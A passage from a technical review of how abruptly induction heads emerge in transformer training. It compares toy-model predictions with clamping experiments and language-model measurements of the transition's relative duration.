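### Starting weights, context length and width

The solvable models disagree about what makes the change sharper.

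| Model | Smaller starting weights | Longer context | Greater width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product, two missing parts | slightly sharper | not in the model | slightly sharper if starting weights shrink with width |
| Product, three missing parts | sharper in proportion | not in the model | sharper if starting weights shrink with width |
| Item–label model | almost no effect | much sharper | no effect |
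| 4-gram model | slightly sharper | no effect | not in the model |

In the item–label model, Muşat and colleagues argue that once β and the output parameter γ have emerged, a very strong gradient makes α emerge quickly. Their proof only bounds the time for this last step at order K², and the coefficients for large K suggest that the step isn't quick by their own definition. With K = 100, β takes 9,700 units of time to reach 1/2, and α reaches 1/2 about 7,500 units later. The ratio of the second time to the first, about 0.8, doesn't shrink as the context grows.

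The loss drops sharply after the plateau. The drop takes about a hundred units after nearly 25,000, a relative duration of about 0.004. Once a few percent of the query's attention is on the correct label, K has little effect on the equations, so the drop takes about as long for long contexts as for short ones. The plateau grows with K², so doubling the context should make the relative duration about four times smaller. Starting weights matter little because untrained attention already provides a weak signal. Starting β at 0.01 instead of zero would shorten the plateau by only about 200 units.

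The 4-gram model, which learns to copy from a fixed distance before it learns induction, comes from Wang, E and colleagues (2024), in *How Transformers Get Rich*. Their theorem leaves the length of the drop open, but the exponential growth of the matching head's weight v, at a rate g, allows an estimate. If the head behaves like a circuit with two missing parts, the error takes about 3.7/g to fall from 99% to 1% of its plateau value, and the plateau before that lasts about

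(ln(w/ε) − 2.6)/g,

where w is the final value of v. The rate g cancels in the ratio, and with it the context length and the weight of the 4-gram component. Only the starting size ε is left, inside a logarithm.

Wang and colleagues illustrate the four phases of learning with a run at ε = 0.01, w = 0.49 and a context of 40 tokens. By this estimate, the change in that run has a relative duration of about 3, which is hardly abrupt. Lowering ε to one millionth would reduce it to about 0.4. These values are high partly because the thresholds are strict. Measuring the change from 90% to 10% of the plateau error instead would give the run at ε = 0.01 a relative duration of about 0.8.

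Width can affect the relative duration through the starting weights. If these weights shrink as one over the square root of the width, the tenfold increase in width from the narrowest to the widest full-scale 2022 model lowers the relative duration from 1.1 to 0.7 with two missing parts and from 0.10 to 0.03 with three. If the training dynamics approach a fixed limit as transformers widen, as they can under µP, the relative duration should also approach a fixed value. None of these models predicts an effect of depth beyond two layers.

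### Completing parts of the circuit by hand

If a jump arises because several parts depend on one another, giving the model some of those parts from the start should make the rest of training smoother. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) tested this in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, using transformers with two attention-only layers, eight heads per layer and a width of 64. Each training sequence contained two images of handwritten characters, each followed by a label, and then a third image of one of the same two characters. The model had to give the matching label. Singh and colleagues drew the labels at random for each sequence, so the model could find the answer only in the context.

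The model first learned to guess between the two labels in the context, which gives 50% accuracy and a loss of ln 2, or 0.69 nats. It plateaued there for a while, as the item–label model does after learning the average of the context. Then the loss dropped almost to zero and accuracy rose to 99.99%, while heads in the second layer began to attend to the correct label. The model also handled characters and pairs of labels it had never seen in training.

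Singh and colleagues then repeated the training while clamping parts of the network. Clamping overwrites chosen activations with ideal values at every update while the rest of the network trains normally. For example, they could force a first-layer head to attend to exactly the previous token from the first update. In the second layer, they kept only the head that had become the strongest induction head and switched off the other seven.

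| Supplied from the start | Left to learn | Loss curve |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | everything | plateau, then a drop lasting about 200,000 sequences |
| attention pattern of one previous-token head | everything else | much the same |
| output of the whole first layer | matching and copying | sharper drop, about 75,000 sequences |
| copying | first layer and matching | short plateau, then a drop of about 50,000 sequences |
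| first layer and copying | matching | close to a smooth exponential |
| first layer and matching | copying | smooth exponential |

(The main text counts these durations in iterations, but the appendix indicates that the axis shows training sequences, of which each update processes 32.)

Singh and colleagues conclude that three interacting subcircuits produce the jump. The first layer finds the previous token and copies it forward, a second subcircuit matches the query to the right key in the second layer, and a third copies the label to the output. These subcircuits correspond to α, β and γ in the item–label model. Earlier researchers had concentrated on finding the right token and mostly assumed that copying it was easy.

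Each subcircuit forms smoothly only when the others are already complete. Singh and colleagues show this with a toy model that has to learn three vectors through their product. When two of the vectors were fixed at their final values, the loss fell along a smooth exponential curve as the third trained. But when all three trained together, measurements of a single vector also showed a plateau and a jump. Each part of a circuit would therefore look abrupt when plotted during ordinary training, and the plots wouldn't reveal which parts are abrupt by themselves.

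The experiment supports the product model's account of the plateau, but not its account of the drop. The model predicts that supplying one of the three parts shortens the wait enormously and leaves the length of the drop almost unchanged, at about 2 units of time. In the transformer, the drop became 2.7 times shorter when the first layer was supplied and 4 times shorter when copying was. One reason could be that the clamp on the first layer also made the remaining task easier. It kept the first layer's output apart from the original tokens, so the induction head no longer had to separate the two.

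Several induction heads formed in the unclamped model, and they did not strengthen together. Singh and colleagues also trained the model with only one second-layer head switched on, once for each of the eight heads. Every head learned the task, but each at a different time and all later than the full model. This supports the argument that the change starts earlier in models with more heads. It also suggests that the change in a large model could last longer than the change in any one of its heads, if different heads form at different times.

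Changing the data mostly changed when the jump happened. Using more kinds of characters delayed it by making matching harder, and using more labels delayed it by making copying harder. Singh and colleagues suggest that a larger vocabulary might delay induction heads in language models for the same reason. The models in their experiment had only two pairs to choose from and received a loss only on the final label, so the results don't show how context length affects abruptness.

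### Two stages within the loss bump

In language models, some parts of the induction circuit may be able to form before others. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) found in *The Developmental Landscape of In-Context Learning* that the bump splits into two stages in a small language model. Previous-token heads start to form in the first stage, and the model completes the induction circuit in the second.

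This order differs from the item–label model, in which the first layer develops last. The difference is probably because previous-token heads are useful on their own in ordinary text, where the token before the current one helps predict the next, but not in item–label sequences. Wang and colleagues similarly argue that in their model, predictions from the last two tokens must come before induction because the first layer already collects both. If previous-token heads are partly formed when the rest of the circuit begins to develop, the solvable models predict a shorter wait and a less abrupt change, because fewer parts are missing.

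The relative duration of the change also depends on which of the two stages marks its start. If the change starts when the first previous-token heads appear, it begins sooner and lasts longer than if it starts when the first induction heads appear.

### Slopes in language models

Aoyama and colleagues measured how fast the prefix-matching score rises after the emergence point, using the slope of the middle segment of their three-part fit. They compared the slopes with a rank correlation, which is 1 if the slope increases at every step.

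| Increased | Slope | Start, in updates | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context length, 32 to 2,048 tokens | steeper (correlation 1.0, p < 0.001) | earlier | not tested separately |
| Repetition in the text | steeper | no significant shift | higher |
| Batch size, 4 to 512 sequences | no detectable trend (0.29, p = 0.49) | earlier | lower |

The slope alone doesn't determine how abrupt the change is relative to when it starts. The duration of the rise is its height divided by its slope, and the relative duration is that result divided by the starting time. The published numbers suggest that larger batches make the change less abrupt. As the batch size increases from 16 to 512 sequences, the start moves from about 3,200 updates to 810, so if the slope stays the same, the relative duration grows about fourfold unless the height also falls. With only eight batch sizes, however, a moderate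 trend in the slope could have gone undetected.

With longer contexts, the rise is steeper but also starts earlier, and these changes have opposite effects on its relative duration. The slopes appear only on a plot, so the published numbers aren't enough to determine how the relative duration changes. The item–label model predicts a sharper change with longer contexts, and the 4-gram model predicts no difference. The steeper slopes seem to favour the item–label model, but Aoyama and colleagues attribute them to the larger number of repeated pairs in longer texts, and their repetition experiment supports this explanation.

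Checkpoint spacing also limits how precisely the duration can be measured. With batches of 16 and 512 sequences, the gap between checkpoints is about a fifth of the emergence time, so relative durations below about 0.2 cannot be distinguished from one another.

The item–label model's prediction is too extreme for real transformers. At the 2022 context length of 8,192 tokens, or about 4,000 pairs, it predicts a relative duration of around two millionths, so the whole drop would fit inside a single update. The small 2022 models had snapshots every 50 updates, and Olsson and colleagues mark the change as a band of training wider than one gap between snapshots. Natural text probably spreads the change out, since it also rewards induction at early positions with few distractors. Adam may do the same by taking larger steps on the plateau than plain gradient descent would.

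### Attention first, accuracy later

Aoyama and colleagues also compared four measures on the same model. All four changed abruptly at around the same time, though accuracy on repeated random tokens rose slightly later than the others. Their regressions give a separate formula for each measure, so the gap can be roughly estimated. The table shows the formulas' results for the batch size and context length of the model they plotted, and for those of Pythia.

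| Measure | Start with 16 sequences of 128 tokens | Start with 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Average rank of the correct token | 9,000 updates | 320 updates |
| Prefix-matching score | 10,400 | 410 |
| Logit attribution | 12,200 | 430 |
| Accuracy | 48,100 | 450 |

By these formulas, attention in the smaller setting starts to rise at 21 million tokens and accuracy at 99 million, almost five times later. The difference still looks small on an axis of a billion tokens. In the Pythia setting, the gap is only 10%. The ratios are uncertain because each formula has its own errors, but the choice of measure clearly affects both the start and the apparent length of the change.

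Accuracy rises late because the correct token can climb from last place to second without affecting it. Changes tend to look more abrupt on a measure with a threshold, like accuracy, than on a graded one.

### Whether larger models change more abruptly

The full-scale 2022 models are the natural place to look for an effect of size, but their snapshots are a factor of 2 apart. If one snapshot falls before the change and the next one after it, the relative duration could be anything up to 1. If a snapshot falls in the middle of the change, the limit rises to 3. The predicted differences between the narrowest and widest models, from 1.1 to 0.7 or from 0.10 to 0.03, are too small to detect with snapshots this far apart.

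Pythia's checkpoints are also too far apart to show precisely how long the change takes. In the 1-billion-parameter model that Xu measured, most of the change falls between the checkpoints at 0.54 and 2.10 billion tokens, so the change's relative duration is at most about 3, with no useful lower limit.

Aoyama and colleagues tested whether model size affects when induction heads emerge, but they don't report testing whether it affects the slope. Their 50-, 125- and 350-million-parameter models would make this test possible because they share the same checkpoints and learning rate. The small 2022 models could also show whether depth matters. Their snapshots, taken every 50 million tokens, would resolve relative durations down to about 0.05 if the change starts at 1 billion tokens. Olsson and colleagues don't publish when the change starts and ends in each model, so the effect of size on abruptness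 remains almost untested.
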